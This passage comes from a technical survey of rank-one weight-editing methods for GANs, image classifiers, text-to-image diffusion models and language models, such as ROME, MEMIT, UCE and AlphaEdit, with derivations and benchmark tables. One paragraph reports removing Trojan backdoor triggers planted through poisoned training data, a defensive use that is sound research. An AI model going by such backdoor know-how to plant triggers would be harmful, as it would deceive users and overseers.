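A treetop covers many locations, and each has its own key. Each of the $S$ keys gives one direction, and these directions form the columns of a matrix $D_S$. The edited weights are $W_0 + \Lambda_S D_S^\top$, where the change $\Lambda_S D_S^\top$ has rank at most $S$. In their main experiments, Bau and colleagues let gradient descent change the layer's whole matrix, and every ten steps they removed any part of the change outside the allowed directions.

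### Copy, paste and context

The interface that Bau and colleagues built lets users specify an edit without seeing this algebra. To put hats on horses, a user browses generated pictures and brushes over a helmet on a rider's head. In this copy step, the layer's activations in the brushed region become the target values. In the paste step, the user places the helmet on one horse's head, and the vectors entering the layer there become the keys. These two steps define an edit, but they don't determine whether it should apply to all heads, all horses, or only brown horses facing left.

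In the context step, the user marks the heads of a few more horses. To find a direction that the marked keys share, the program rescales the space by $C^{-1/2}$ so that ordinary keys spread out equally in all directions, finds the direction along which the marked keys are largest, and converts it back to the original space. The result for a single marked key is $C^{-1}k_*$, as before. With several marked keys, the user can keep one direction for a narrow edit or more for a broader one. Replacing domes with trees used one direction, and replacing domes with spires used ten.

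After about eight seconds of computation on a single graphics processor, the generator put hats on horses of many kinds and poses. Neither the training photographs nor the original model's pictures showed horses wearing hats. In other edits, children's eyebrows became bushy moustaches, horses' tails grew longer, and earrings of many shapes disappeared after the user removed one set. Several edits could also be combined in one model. A church model lost its watermarks, gained crowds in front of the buildings, and then grew trees from its towers.

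The layer to edit should be one where the activations at each location determine their part of the image largely independently of neighbouring activations. To test for this, Bau and colleagues rendered small patches of activations in isolation and used FID to compare the results with crops of the same size from complete images. Layers 6 to 11 of StyleGAN2 scored well, as did layers 4 and above of Progressive GAN. The researchers edited the seventh convolution layer for churches and the ninth for faces.

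### Domes and smiles

To compare the method with alternatives, Bau and colleagues tested three edits, each on 10,000 generated images. They used a segmentation network to count the dome pixels that had changed to the intended category, and a classifier to count smiling faces. They measured side effects by LPIPS outside the edited region; a lower score means less unintended change.

Two of the alternatives dropped parts of the method. One tuned a single layer without restricting the direction of the change, and the other tuned all the weights. Another alternative left the weights unchanged and used Neural Best-Buddies, which matches points between two images, to warp the edited region and copy it onto each new image.

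| Method | Domes to spires | LPIPS | Domes to trees | LPIPS | Smiling faces | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted directions, several context regions | 92.03% | 0.02 | 48.65% | 0.03 | 84.37% | 0.04 |
| The same, with $\Lambda$ optimised directly | 80.03% | 0.10 | 59.43% | 0.13 | 87.44% | 0.14 |
| The same, with context from one image | 90.14% | 0.04 | 39.72% | 0.03 | 82.12% | 0.05 |
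| One layer, any direction | 80.69% | 0.29 | 41.32% | 0.45 | 90.94% | 0.30 |
| All weights | 41.16% | 0.36 | 10.16% | 0.31 | 85.78% | 0.40 |
| Copying pixels | 69.99% | 0.08 | 46.44% | 0.09 | 94.81% | 0.32 |
| No edit | – | – | – | – | 78.37% | – |

For spires, editing one layer instead of all the weights raised the share of changed dome pixels from 41% to 81%. That step also switched from comparing pictures to comparing activations, so the experiment does not separate the effects of the two changes. Restricting the direction then added 11 percentage points, but it had a larger effect on the rest of the picture, where LPIPS fell from 0.29 to 0.02. It reduced side effects similarly in the other two edits.

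The comparison somewhat favours the method. As Bau and colleagues describe them, the versions without a restricted direction minimised only the mismatch with the edited examples and left out the term that protects other images. Damage elsewhere is therefore unsurprising, and these versions might have done better with the full objective. Bau and colleagues also did not test plain $k_*$ as the direction, so these results don't show how much the correction by $C^{-1}$ contributed. Changing a dome into a spire counted as successful if the segmentation network classified the dome's pixels as building, which a plain roof might also achieve.

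Changing domes to trees was much harder. The restricted method changed fewer than half of the dome pixels. Optimising $\Lambda$ directly changed more of them but did more damage elsewhere. Because the result was meant to look fantastical, nobody rated its realism.

The method ranked near the bottom at adding smiles. In the unedited model, 7,837 of the 10,000 faces already smiled. The restricted edit raised this to 8,437, compared with 8,578 for tuning all the weights and 9,481 for copying pixels. But both alternatives changed the rest of the face far more. In paired comparisons with the restricted edit, hired judges found the copied smiles more realistic only 9.8% of the time, and those from tuning all the weights only 8.7% of the time.

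### Watermarks

The StyleGAN2 church model sometimes drew text across its pictures because some of its training photographs had stock-photo watermarks. In 1,000 generated images, Bau and colleagues counted 64 watermarks in the middle and 26 at the bottom. They first tried to remove them by switching off units, as in *GAN Dissection*. They needed only ten annotated images to identify the 60 units most strongly associated with the text. Switching off the first 30 removed the middle watermarks but left 6 at the bottom. Switching off all 60 still left 4 and began to distort the buildings.

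Next they used the ten annotated images as context for a rank-one update. The target was one image from which switching off 30 units had cleanly removed the watermark. The update removed every watermark from the 1,000 images and changed little else, so it worked better than switching off units. This is probably because a unit that helps produce watermarks usually helps produce other things too, and switching it off removes those as well. The direction $d$ weighs all the input channels together, so it can respond strongly to the combination that marks text and weakly to other patterns that use some of the same channels.

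### Reversing the link between windows and reflections

All these edits replace something at the place where it appears. A Progressive GAN trained on kitchens had also learned a relationship between distant parts of a picture, in which light reflects from the tabletops when windows appear on a wall. Bau and colleagues tried to reverse this relationship.

The researchers generated two versions of each of 15 kitchens, one with the window units switched on and one with them off. A user marked the areas far from the windows where the reflected light differed between the two. Gradient descent then changed one layer's weights so that these areas came out dark in the version with windows and bright in the version without. Every ten steps, the researchers replaced the change with the closest rank-one matrix. They repeated the search at each layer and kept the sixth, where a rank-one change fitted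 best. In the edited model, adding windows dimmed the tabletops and removing them brought the reflections back.

The evidence for this edit is a set of example pictures, with no count of how often the reversal worked. The experiment supports the claim that one rank-one change can reverse a relationship between distant objects. It doesn't test the formula for finding that change, because the direction came from the search rather than from $C^{-1}k_*$.

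### The same update in image classifiers

Classifiers provide stronger evidence that these edits generalise, because their right and wrong answers are easy to count. In *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, including Bau, wanted a network to recognise vehicles on snowy roads. They replaced the road in one photograph of a police van with a snow texture. They used the vectors entering a layer at the snowy region as the keys, and the layer's outputs for the ordinary road as the values. The rank-one update then made the network treat snowy roads more like ordinary ones.

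The only example used for the edit was a police van, but errors also fell for several other kinds of vehicle. Fine-tuning on the same example brought no improvement. As a side effect of the edit, accuracy fell slightly on 246 test images that contained snow for other reasons, such as pictures of skis, from 92.27% to 91.05%, or three fewer images classified correctly.

In a larger test, Santurkar and colleagues altered many objects automatically, for instance by giving cars wooden wheels. Edits made with three examples from one class often removed more than 20% of the errors that the alterations caused in other classes. Fine-tuning helped with the class in the examples but usually caused more errors than it fixed in other classes. Unlike Bau and colleagues, Santurkar and colleagues got better results by matching keys and values over the whole image than over the altered region alone. They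 suspected that the unaltered regions helped preserve the old associations.

Yang and colleagues used the update against Trojans, hidden triggers that an attacker plants through poisoned training data. On a small image dataset, the trigger fooled the network 99.94% of the time. Editing the final layer with one cleaned image cut this to 2.57%, while overall accuracy fell from 93.67% to 92.93%. Fine-tuning on one image left the trigger working 73.07% of the time. No single layer was best to edit in every case, and choosing the layers separately for each case lowered the trigger's success rate to 1.34%. The task favoured the method because the network already computed the right value whenever the trigger was absent, so the edit only had to attach that value to another key.

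### Edits the method could not make

The copy step imposes a similar condition on generators. Its target values come from activations in another generated picture, so the generator must already be able to draw the helmet or the treetop somewhere. The user also has to find a good example, mark the right context, and choose a layer and a rank, usually by trial and error.

Even then, the edit can fail or stop halfway. An edit that removed glasses left the side pieces on some faces, and left the distortion that lenses cause around the eyes. In his talk, Bau listed a door in the sky, the case that started the work, as difficult. MIT News reported that some of the researchers' attempted changes did not take effect. Bau acknowledged in his doctoral thesis, *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), that the method can change only certain kinds of rules.

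The 2020 method cannot make some edits, including changes of shape. In *Rewriting Geometric Rules of a GAN*, Wang, Bau and Zhu (2022) asked users to drag points on ten generated pictures, for instance to curl a cat's ears, and tried to make the generator do the same to every cat. There was no picture of curled ears to copy from. They measured the LPIPS distance between the edited region and the shape the user had drawn. For cats, the 2020 method left the ears in their old shape. It scored 0.53 with a rank-one update, and raising the rank to 50 made no difference.

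Wang and colleagues went back to comparing finished pictures and dealt with overfitting by generating more training examples. They kept each cat's code for StyleGAN's early layers, which preserved its shape, and drew random codes for the later ones. This gave them as many differently coloured cats as they needed, and the same warp applied to all of them. With these examples, a rank-50 update to one layer reduced the distance to 0.30. Updates of rank 1 or 5 were too small to produce sharp changes to the ears.

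Tuning all the weights, which Bau and colleagues had rejected, also worked better with the extra examples. Without them, Wang and colleagues measured a distance of 0.40 for cats and 0.43 for horses. With them, the distance fell to 0.28 and 0.25, slightly better than changing a single layer. The number of weights was therefore only part of the reason for the overfitting in 2020. A few examples can be enough to tune the whole generator if it can produce many variations of each one.

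## The same method in text-to-image models and language models

When Bau and colleagues edited a GAN to put hats on horses, a person had to brush over the horses' heads, because a GAN offers no other way to specify which part of a picture an edit should affect. This is easier in a model that takes a prompt, because a word such as "roses" already specifies what to edit, and the vector that represents the word can serve as the key. Researchers adapted the rank-one update to language models in 2022 and to text-to-image models in 2023. They kept most of the algebra but needed new ways to choose the keys and the target values.

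### Why cross-attention is convenient to edit

Stable Diffusion normally generates red roses for the prompt "a field of roses". *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov, 2023) introduces TIME, a method for making the same prompt produce blue roses. TIME changes only the cross-attention matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$, which turn each token's vector into an attention key and an attention value.

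The input to these two matrices comes entirely from the text encoder, so for a given prompt, the vector for "roses" is the same at every denoising step and every location in the picture, whatever the starting noise. Each matrix's output is a linear function of that vector, so a formula can give the new weights without gradient descent. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16 cross-attention layers, and their $W_K$ and $W_V$ matrices make up 2.2% of the diffusion model's parameters.

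The word "key" now has two meanings. If we regard $W_K$ and $W_V$ as linear associative memories, the token's vector is the memory key for both. $W_K$ returns the attention key as its memory value, and $W_V$ returns the attention value.

### Making roses blue with TIME

TIME takes a source prompt, such as "a pack of roses", and a destination prompt, such as "a pack of blue roses". Let $c_i$ be the text encoder's vector for a source token and $c_i^*$ its vector for the same word in the destination prompt. "Blue" does not appear in the source prompt, so TIME drops its vector. But the text encoder mixes information between tokens, so the destination vector for "roses" still reflects the colour.

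Let $W$ stand for either matrix. The target for each token is the output that the old matrix gives for the destination vector, $v_i^* = Wc_i^*$. The new matrix $W'$ minimises

$$\sum_i \lVert W'c_i - v_i^*\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert W' - W\rVert^2.$$

The first term measures how far the source tokens are from their new targets, and the second how far the weights have moved. Setting the derivative to zero and collecting the terms in $W'$ gives

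$$W' = \Big(\lambda W + \sum_i v_i^*c_i^\top\Big)\Big(\lambda I + \sum_i c_ic_i^\top\Big)^{-1}.$$

The inverse exists whenever $\lambda$ is positive. The formula is easier to interpret when the edit involves a single token with vector $c$. For any token vector $u$, the edited matrix then returns

$$W'u = Wu + \frac{c^\top u}{\lambda + \lVert c\rVert^2}\,W(c^* - c).$$

Here $W(c^*-c)$ is the shift from ordinary roses to blue ones, and the fraction is the share of that shift that $u$ receives. "Roses" receives nearly all of it if $\lambda$ is small. "Poppies" receives some too, because the vectors of similar words overlap. Raising $\lambda$ shrinks both shares in the same proportion, so it makes a one-token edit weaker but no more selective.

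To test the method, Orgad and colleagues wrote 147 edits, each with five related prompts whose images should change and five neighbouring prompts whose images should not. For example, after an edit from "a dog" to "a green dog", a puppy should be green but a cat should not. They kept the 104 edits whose results the original model could already draw when the prompt described them. They generated 24 images for each prompt and used CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches a picture, to classify each image as the old or the new version.

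| | New version, edited prompt | New version, related prompts | Old version, neighbouring prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.50% | 12.33% | 90.13% |
| TIME | 88.10% | 69.04% | 68.34% |
| Original model, change written into the prompt | 98.08% | 94.72% | 90.13% |

In the edited model, "a vase of roses" gave blue roses and "a poppy field" stayed red, but the averages show that many neighbouring prompts did change. General image quality did not decline, with FID at 12.67 before editing and 12.10 after. On a small validation set of eight edits, raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 100,000 cut success on related prompts from 67.8% to 33.1% but raised specificity only from 65.4% to 74.5%. This is roughly what the one-token formula predicts.

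### Editing the model or editing the prompt

The last row of the table shows that writing "blue" into the prompt works better than TIME on all three measures, partly because Orgad and colleagues discarded the 43 edits for which the explicit prompt often failed. Still, someone who writes their own prompts has little reason to edit the weights. TIME is more useful to a company that wants to change what its users get when they leave a detail out of a prompt.

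Such a company could instead rewrite prompts automatically to correct the imbalance in the original model, which showed women in only 4% of its images of CEOs and 12% of its images of physicians. However, the rewriting has to suit each prompt. Adding "male" or "female" at random before each profession would even out the numbers but also produce prompts for a pregnant male doctor. After TIME edited "physician" towards women, the model generated more women as surgeons and neurologists, and only women for "a pregnant doctor". After TIME edited a profession towards men, prompts that explicitly requested a woman still produced one 99.7% of the time.

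The closest equivalent in steering is to add $c^*-c$ to the vector for "roses" before it enters cross-attention. If $\lambda$ is close to zero, this gives the same attention keys and values for that token as the one-token edit, without changing the weights. But an operator has to find the right token in every prompt, because adding the same vector to every token would probably turn other things blue as well. With TIME, the overlap $c^\top u$ determines how much of the shift each token receives. This is automatic, but it sometimes affects the wrong tokens.

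### A list of concepts to preserve

When Orgad and colleagues edited a model to show more software developers as women, it also showed more CEOs as women. The overlap causes more problems as the number of edits grows. When they made 82 of their edits at once, 89% of images for the edited prompts showed the new version, but specificity fell to 47%.

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, replaced TIME's general penalty on weight changes with a list of concepts to protect. Their method, UCE, takes a set $E$ of concepts to edit and a set $P$ to preserve, and minimises

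$$\sum_{i\in E}\lVert W'c_i - v_i^*\rVert^2 + \sum_{j\in P}\lVert W'c_j - Wc_j\rVert^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $W'$ times the sum of all the $cc^\top$ matrices on one side, as before. Subtracting $W$ times the same sum from both sides leaves the weight change:

$$W' - W = \sum_{i\in E}(v_i^* - Wc_i)\,c_i^\top\Big(\sum_{i\in E}c_ic_i^\top + \sum_{j\in P}c_jc_j^\top\Big)^{-1}.$$

If the preserve list contains only the coordinate directions, each scaled by $\sqrt\lambda$, the second sum becomes $\lambda I$ and the formula reduces to TIME's. TIME therefore protects every direction equally, while UCE protects the directions that the listed concepts use.

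A small example shows the benefit and the drawback. Suppose token vectors have two entries, with "roses" at $(1,0)$, "poppies" at $(0.6,0.8)$ and "sky" at $(0,1)$. The table gives the share of the shift towards blue that each word receives.

| Word | TIME, $\lambda = 0.1$ | UCE, preserving poppies | UCE, preserving poppies and sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| roses | 0.91 | 1 | 0.82 |
| poppies | 0.55 | 0 | 0.30 |
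| sky | 0 | −0.75 | −0.24 |

With poppies on the list, UCE edits roses fully and leaves poppies unchanged, but it moves the unlisted sky a long way in the opposite direction. Listing the sky as well forces a compromise among all three. Real token vectors have many more entries, which leaves more room to separate words, but a long enough list leads to the same conflict.

The choice of $v_i^*$ determines what kind of edit UCE makes. To erase an artist's style, Gandikota and colleagues used the output for "art" as the target for the artist's name. To reduce nudity, they used the output for an empty prompt. To balance the genders shown for a profession, they added multiples of the vectors for "male" and "female", adjusting the multiples after each round of test images. Once a profession was close enough to balance, they moved it to the preserve list so that later edits would not change it. Across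 35 professions, UCE reduced the average deviation from an even split from 0.67 to 0.22. TIME reached 0.44, or 0.31 with a preserve list.

UCE could also make many edits at once. Gandikota and colleagues took 1,000 artists, erased some and preserved the rest. With 100 erased, FID on ordinary prompts was 15.09, close to the original model's 14.49. With 500 erased, it was 72.40, and the CLIP score for how well images matched their prompts fell from 31.32 to 21.06. The experiment doesn't show how much of this damage came from the extra erasures, because each additional artist erased was also one fewer preserved. The scores also don't show whether the model lost a style or only its link to a name.

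### ROME

In a language model, a fact can be written as a subject, a relation and an object, such as the Space Needle, its location, and Seattle. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, changed such facts with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which could, for example, replace Seattle with Paris. ROME edits one MLP. The MLP's first matrix expands the vector at each token, a nonlinear function acts on the result, and a second matrix, the down-projection, shrinks it back to its original size. ROME treats the down-projection as a memory.

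The key $k_*$ is the expanded vector at the subject's last token, "Needle", where the model has already combined the words of the name. Meng and colleagues chose the token and the layer by causal tracing, an experiment discussed in a later section. Since the vector also depends on the text before the name, they averaged it over 50 short random passages ending in "Space Needle".

Finding the value $v_*$ takes more work, because no formula converts "Paris" into a vector at a middle layer. ROME overwrites the MLP's output at "Needle" with a trial vector $z$, lets the rest of the model run, and adjusts $z$ by gradient descent to minimise

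$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^N -\log P_z(o^* \mid x_j + p) \;+\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_z(\cdot\mid p')\,\Vert\,P(\cdot\mid p')\big).$$

Here $o^*$ is "Paris", $p$ is a prompt about the Space Needle's location, and the $x_j$ are random passages placed before $p$. The second term compares the predictions with and without $z$ for a prompt $p'$ such as "Space Needle is a", to discourage changes to what kind of thing the Space Needle is.

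Overwriting one activation makes the model answer "Paris" in that run without changing the weights, which is a form of activation steering. ROME then makes the change permanent by applying the rank-one formula from the previous section to the pair $(k_*, v_*)$, with $C$ estimated from Wikipedia text. Because the down-projection is linear, the formula gives the whole update. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies the same steps to Mamba, a non-transformer language model, since any matrix can serve as the memory.

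### ROME compared with a steering vector and a prompt

For any key $k$ that enters the edited layer, ROME adds

$$\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}\,(v_* - Wk_*)$$

to the output. The vector on the right is always the same, and the fraction sets its strength. At the Space Needle's own key the strength is 1, and at other keys it varies. An ordinary steering vector's strength does not vary, so using $v_* - Wk_*$ as one would probably place other landmarks in Paris too. An operator could add it only at the last token of "Space Needle", but would then need a separate program to recognise the name.

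Another option is to begin the prompt by stating that the Space Needle is in Paris. This is easy to do and to undo, but the statement has to be in every prompt, and with thousands of facts someone must select the relevant ones. In their main experiments, Meng and colleagues compared ROME only with other ways of changing weights, so those results don't show whether it works better than a statement in the prompt or a steering vector.

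### Three tests of an edited fact

A useful edit should survive rewording and leave similar facts alone. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements, to measure this with three scores:

- Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model gives the new object a higher probability than the true one on the edited prompt.
- The paraphrase score is the same share on reworded prompts.
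- The neighbourhood score uses similar subjects that share the original object, such as other landmarks in Seattle. It is the share of cases in which the true object is still the more probable one.

The neighbourhood score measures specificity. The results below are for single edits to GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 7,500 test cases.

| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
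|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning one layer, limited weight change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Fine-tuning could either generalise an edit to paraphrases or leave facts about similar subjects unchanged, but ROME did both. After Meng and colleagues changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model described him as a physician in other sentences too. It still placed the physicist Robert Millikan in astronomy, as it had before the edit.

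These scores are lenient because they only compare two probabilities. The average gap in favour of the new object was 97.9 percentage points on the edited prompts but 62.7 on paraphrases. Fifteen volunteers also compared texts from ROME with texts from the limited fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's as more consistent with the new fact, but 1.3 times less likely to rate them as more fluent, a difference that the automatic measures missed.

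ROME's edits work in only one direction. A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris can still name the Space Needle when asked for Seattle's best-known landmark, because the second prompt has a different subject and therefore a different key.

### MEMIT

ROME inserts one fact at a time. Meng, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, wanted to insert thousands at once, and their method, MEMIT, drops the requirement that each new pair hold exactly. Let $K_0$ and $V_0$ contain the old keys and values, and $K_1$ and $V_1$ the new ones. MEMIT minimises the total squared error over both:

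$$\lVert WK_0 - V_0\rVert^2 + \lVert WK_1 - V_1\rVert^2.$$

At the minimum, the new weights $W_0 + \Delta$ satisfy

$$(W_0+\Delta)(K_0K_0^\top + K_1K_1^\top) = V_0K_0^\top + V_1K_1^\top.$$

As in the earlier derivation, MEMIT assumes that the old weights already satisfy $W_0K_0K_0^\top = V_0K_0^\top$. Subtracting this leaves

$$\Delta = (V_1 - W_0K_1)\,K_1^\top\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}, \qquad C_0 = K_0K_0^\top.$$

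This has the same form as UCE's weight change, with ordinary text as the preserve list. Nobody knows all the old keys, so Meng and colleagues averaged $kk^\top$ over a sample of text and multiplied the average by a constant, typically 15,000. In effect, the old knowledge has the weight of 15,000 ordinary keys, regardless of how many new keys are added.

MEMIT also divides each edit among several layers. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, it uses layers 3 to 8. MEMIT first uses gradient descent to find the vector that the residual stream should hold after layer 8 for the model to state the new fact. It then updates layer 3 to supply one sixth of the difference between this vector and the current one. Because changing one layer alters the inputs to the next, MEMIT runs the model again before updating layer 4, which supplies a fifth of the remaining difference. It continues in this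 way up to layer 8, which supplies the rest.

The table shows GPT-J's scores on CounterFact after 10,000 edits. ROME made them one after another, and MEMIT made them all in one batch.

| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 15.2% | 17.7% | 83.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 99.4% | 77.0% | 46.9% |
| ROME | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| MEMIT | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% |

ROME's scores are about what a model would get by choosing between the two answers at random. It worked well for up to 10 edits and had begun to decline by 32. Fine-tuning scored higher, but the model could no longer write normal text. For small numbers of edits, ROME generalised better to paraphrases than MEMIT, probably because ROME stores each new pair exactly. MEMIT remains a standard method, and *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) uses it to represent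 the whole family.

### Many edits in succession

A single batch of 10,000 facts is a favourable test. Someone who maintains a model would more likely add facts as they change, so each update would start from weights that earlier updates had already disturbed. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), MEMIT made up to 2,000 edits to GPT-J one at a time, and the neighbourhood score fell continuously. MEMIT still forgot some of its earlier edits, though just over a third as many as ROME did.

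Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to prevent the damage by restricting the directions in which an update can act. They collected keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts as $K_0$ and looked for directions that none of these keys use, which together form the null space. These are the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^\top$ with eigenvalue zero. With those eigenvectors as the columns of $\hat U$, the matrix $P = \hat U\hat U^\top$ removes everything outside the null space. For any update $\Delta$,

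$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0,$$

so the layer's outputs for the sampled keys stay the same. AlphaEdit then chooses $\Delta$ to minimise

$$\lVert (W+\Delta P)K_1 - V_1\rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta PK_p\rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta P\rVert^2,$$

where $K_p$ holds the keys of earlier edits. The second term protects those edits, and the third keeps the update small.

The guarantee is only approximate. Real eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so Fang and colleagues count anything up to 0.01 as zero, and the sampled outputs can still change slightly. The guarantee also doesn't cover keys outside the sample. Suppose that every sampled key has a third entry of zero, and the key to edit is $(1, 0, 0.1)$. The update can act only through the third entry, so to add $(4,2)$ to the output it must multiply that entry by $(40,20)$. An unsampled key with a third entry of 1 would then have $(40,20)$ added to its output.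 The third term in the objective discourages such large updates, but only by making the edit less complete.

Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits in successive batches of 100. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated the experiment and continued to 10,000. These are the CounterFact results for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters:

| Source and method | Edits | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
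|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, no edit | 0 | 7.85% | 10.58% | 89.48% |
| The same, ROME | 2,000 | 64.40% | 61.42% | 49.44% |
| The same, MEMIT | 2,000 | 65.65% | 64.65% | 51.56% |
| The same, AlphaEdit | 2,000 | 98.90% | 94.22% | 67.88% |
| Suresh and Hariharan, AlphaEdit | 2,000 | 99.25% | 93.40% | 68.96% |
| The same | 5,000 | 49.02% | 49.74% | 49.49% |
| The same | 10,000 | 69.35% | 60.75% | 52.86% |

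AlphaEdit had an advantage at 2,000 edits, but it was much smaller on GPT-J, where MEMIT also reached 98.55% efficacy. The neighbourhood score had already fallen by more than 20 points, so protecting 100,000 sampled facts didn't fully protect the neighbours of the edited ones. By 5,000 edits, all three scores were close to the 50% that random choices would give, possibly because the null space had filled up. Some models partly recovered by 10,000 edits, and GPT-J's efficacy returned to 97.83%. Suresh and Hariharan could not say whether that recovery was genuine.

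The edits also affected abilities they were not meant to change. Fang and colleagues found that AlphaEdit preserved performance on six general language tasks through 3,000 edits, while scores with other editing methods approached zero. But in the reproduction, Llama 3's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had dropped from about 0.6 to about 0.1 by 10,000 edits. Its score on a test of whether it refuses unsafe requests and answers harmless ones also fell sharply after about 5,000 edits.

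Suresh and Hariharan found that the edited models wrote incoherent text even at 2,000 edits, where the probability scores were excellent. They fixed an error in the text-generation code, which helped the unedited models but not the edited ones. The cause could be another error in the code or damage from the edits. In either case, high scores on the three tests do not show that a model can still write well.

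The method's success also depends on the model's design. It worked on Qwen2.5-3B, with 99.80% efficacy after 2,000 edits, but reached only 45.25% on Gemma-2-2B and 48.85% on Phi-3. Gemma-2 rescales the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, so the value the editor stores may not be the one later layers receive. Suresh and Hariharan suggest this is the likely cause of Gemma-2's low score, but they did not test it by changing the method.

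### Language models that fill in masks

All these editors were designed for models that generate text from left to right. A masked diffusion language model starts with a row of masked positions and fills in a few at each step, using the text on both sides. Park and Jo (2026) adapted MEMIT to two such models, LLaDA and Dream, in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*. They placed one mask after the prompt for each token of the new object, then computed the key and the value from this input. The best place to edit was the same as in left-to-right models, an early-to-middle MLP at the subject's last token.

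One-token objects were easy to edit, but edits to longer objects often failed. Park and Jo compared each model with a left-to-right model of similar size, using 200 facts for each object length. The table shows how often the edited model generated the new object.

| Tokens in the new object | Llama 3 | LLaDA | Qwen2.5 | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 92% | 100% | 97% |
| 2 | 95% | 60% | 99% | 88% |
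| 3 | 92% | 33% | 97% | 47% |
| 4 | 89% | 27% | 95% | 34% |

The problem did not show up on CounterFact because about 98% of its objects are a single token for LLaDA. Longer objects failed because gradient descent optimises the value only for the input in which the whole object is masked. If an edit changes Lionel Messi's team to "Inter Miami", for example, the value makes the model predict both words while both positions are masked. But once the model has filled in "Inter", it has to predict "Miami" from a different input. Park and Jo tested this by starting with edits after which the model predicted every token correctly from the fully masked input, and then revealing one correct token. In LLaDA, this made at least one remaining prediction wrong in 33% to 53% of cases, depending on the object's length.

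Park and Jo corrected this by revealing random parts of the new object while optimising the value, leaving the weight-update formula unchanged. For four-token objects, this raised success from 27% to 73% in LLaDA and from 34% to 80% in Dream. Success on paraphrases remained lower, at 36% in LLaDA and 60% in Dream. The same correction raised AlphaEdit's success on four-token objects in LLaDA from 34% to 91%.

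## Weight directions that are discovered instead of specified

The edits described so far all began with a stated goal, such as a treetop on a tower or a new team for Lionel Messi. Cherepkov and colleagues instead searched the weights of StyleGAN2 for changes that had any clear effect, then looked at the pictures to see what each change did.

Cherepkov and colleagues looked for weight-space directions, which are fixed changes $\xi$ to the weights $\theta$ such that $\theta + t\xi$ has the same recognisable effect at every latent code $z$, where $t$ sets the strength. StyleGAN2 has too many weights to search all at once, so they searched one convolution layer at a time, and even then they had to narrow the search further.

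### Three search methods

The optimisation-based method adapts Voynov and Babenko's method for latent codes. As in their method, a reconstructor trains together with the directions. It compares two pictures and predicts which of 64 directions produced the difference and how strongly that direction was applied. But here both pictures have the same code $z$, and the second comes from the shifted weights $\theta + t\xi_k$.

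A layer with 512 input channels, 512 output channels and 3×3 kernels has about 2.4 million weights, too many to learn 64 directions freely. Cherepkov and colleagues therefore flattened the kernels into a matrix and took its singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_iv_i^\top.$$

Each singular value $\sigma_i$ sets the size of one piece, and this layer has at most 512 singular values. The method learns shifts to the singular values only, so the edited matrix is $\sum_i (\sigma_i + t\,\xi^{(i)})\,u_iv_i^\top$. The edit can strengthen, weaken or reverse patterns the layer already uses, but it can't add new ones, whereas the rank-one update of Bau and colleagues can.

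The spectrum-based method assumes that the most interesting directions are those that change the picture most. Binxu Wang and Carlos Ponce had already applied this idea to latent codes. For a small weight change $\delta$, with $d$ as the LPIPS distance, the average squared change in the picture is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}_z\, d^2\big(G_\theta(z),\,G_{\theta+\delta}(z)\big) \approx \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta.$$

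There is no first-order term because the distance is at its minimum, zero, at $\delta = 0$. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Its eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues are the directions that change the picture fastest.

For the layer above, $H$ would have more than five trillion entries, so nobody computes it in full. If $g$ is the gradient of the average squared distance, the method starts from a random vector $v$ and repeatedly replaces it with

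$$\frac{g(\varepsilon v) - g(-\varepsilon v)}{2\varepsilon\lVert v\rVert},$$

which approximates multiplying $v$ by $H$ and rescaling. Each multiplication enlarges the directions with large eigenvalues relative to the others. If one eigenvalue is four times another, ten repetitions multiply the ratio between the two components by about a million. Cherepkov and colleagues used ten repetitions for each eigenvector, with 512 random codes to estimate the gradient. They found 64 eigenvectors one after another, keeping each perpendicular to those before it.

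A weight change can have a large perceptual effect without being meaningful, for example if it ruins every picture. The hybrid method tries to correct for this by first computing the top eigenvectors, then training a reconstructor to find distinguishable combinations of them. This limits the search to weight changes with visible effects but still favours directions with different effects.

### What the searches found in a horse generator

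None of the methods labels the directions it finds. Someone has to generate images for each direction at different strengths and from several latent codes, then decide whether the change looks realistic and can be described. This takes one person a few minutes for 64 directions.

Cherepkov and colleagues applied each method to the fourth layer of a StyleGAN2 trained on horses and labelled the results by hand. As a baseline, they changed one singular value at a time, which is a rank-one update whose row and column both come from the layer.

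| Method | Effects identified from 64 directions |
|---|---|
| One singular value | thickness |
| Optimisation-based | thickness, rotation, distance between legs |
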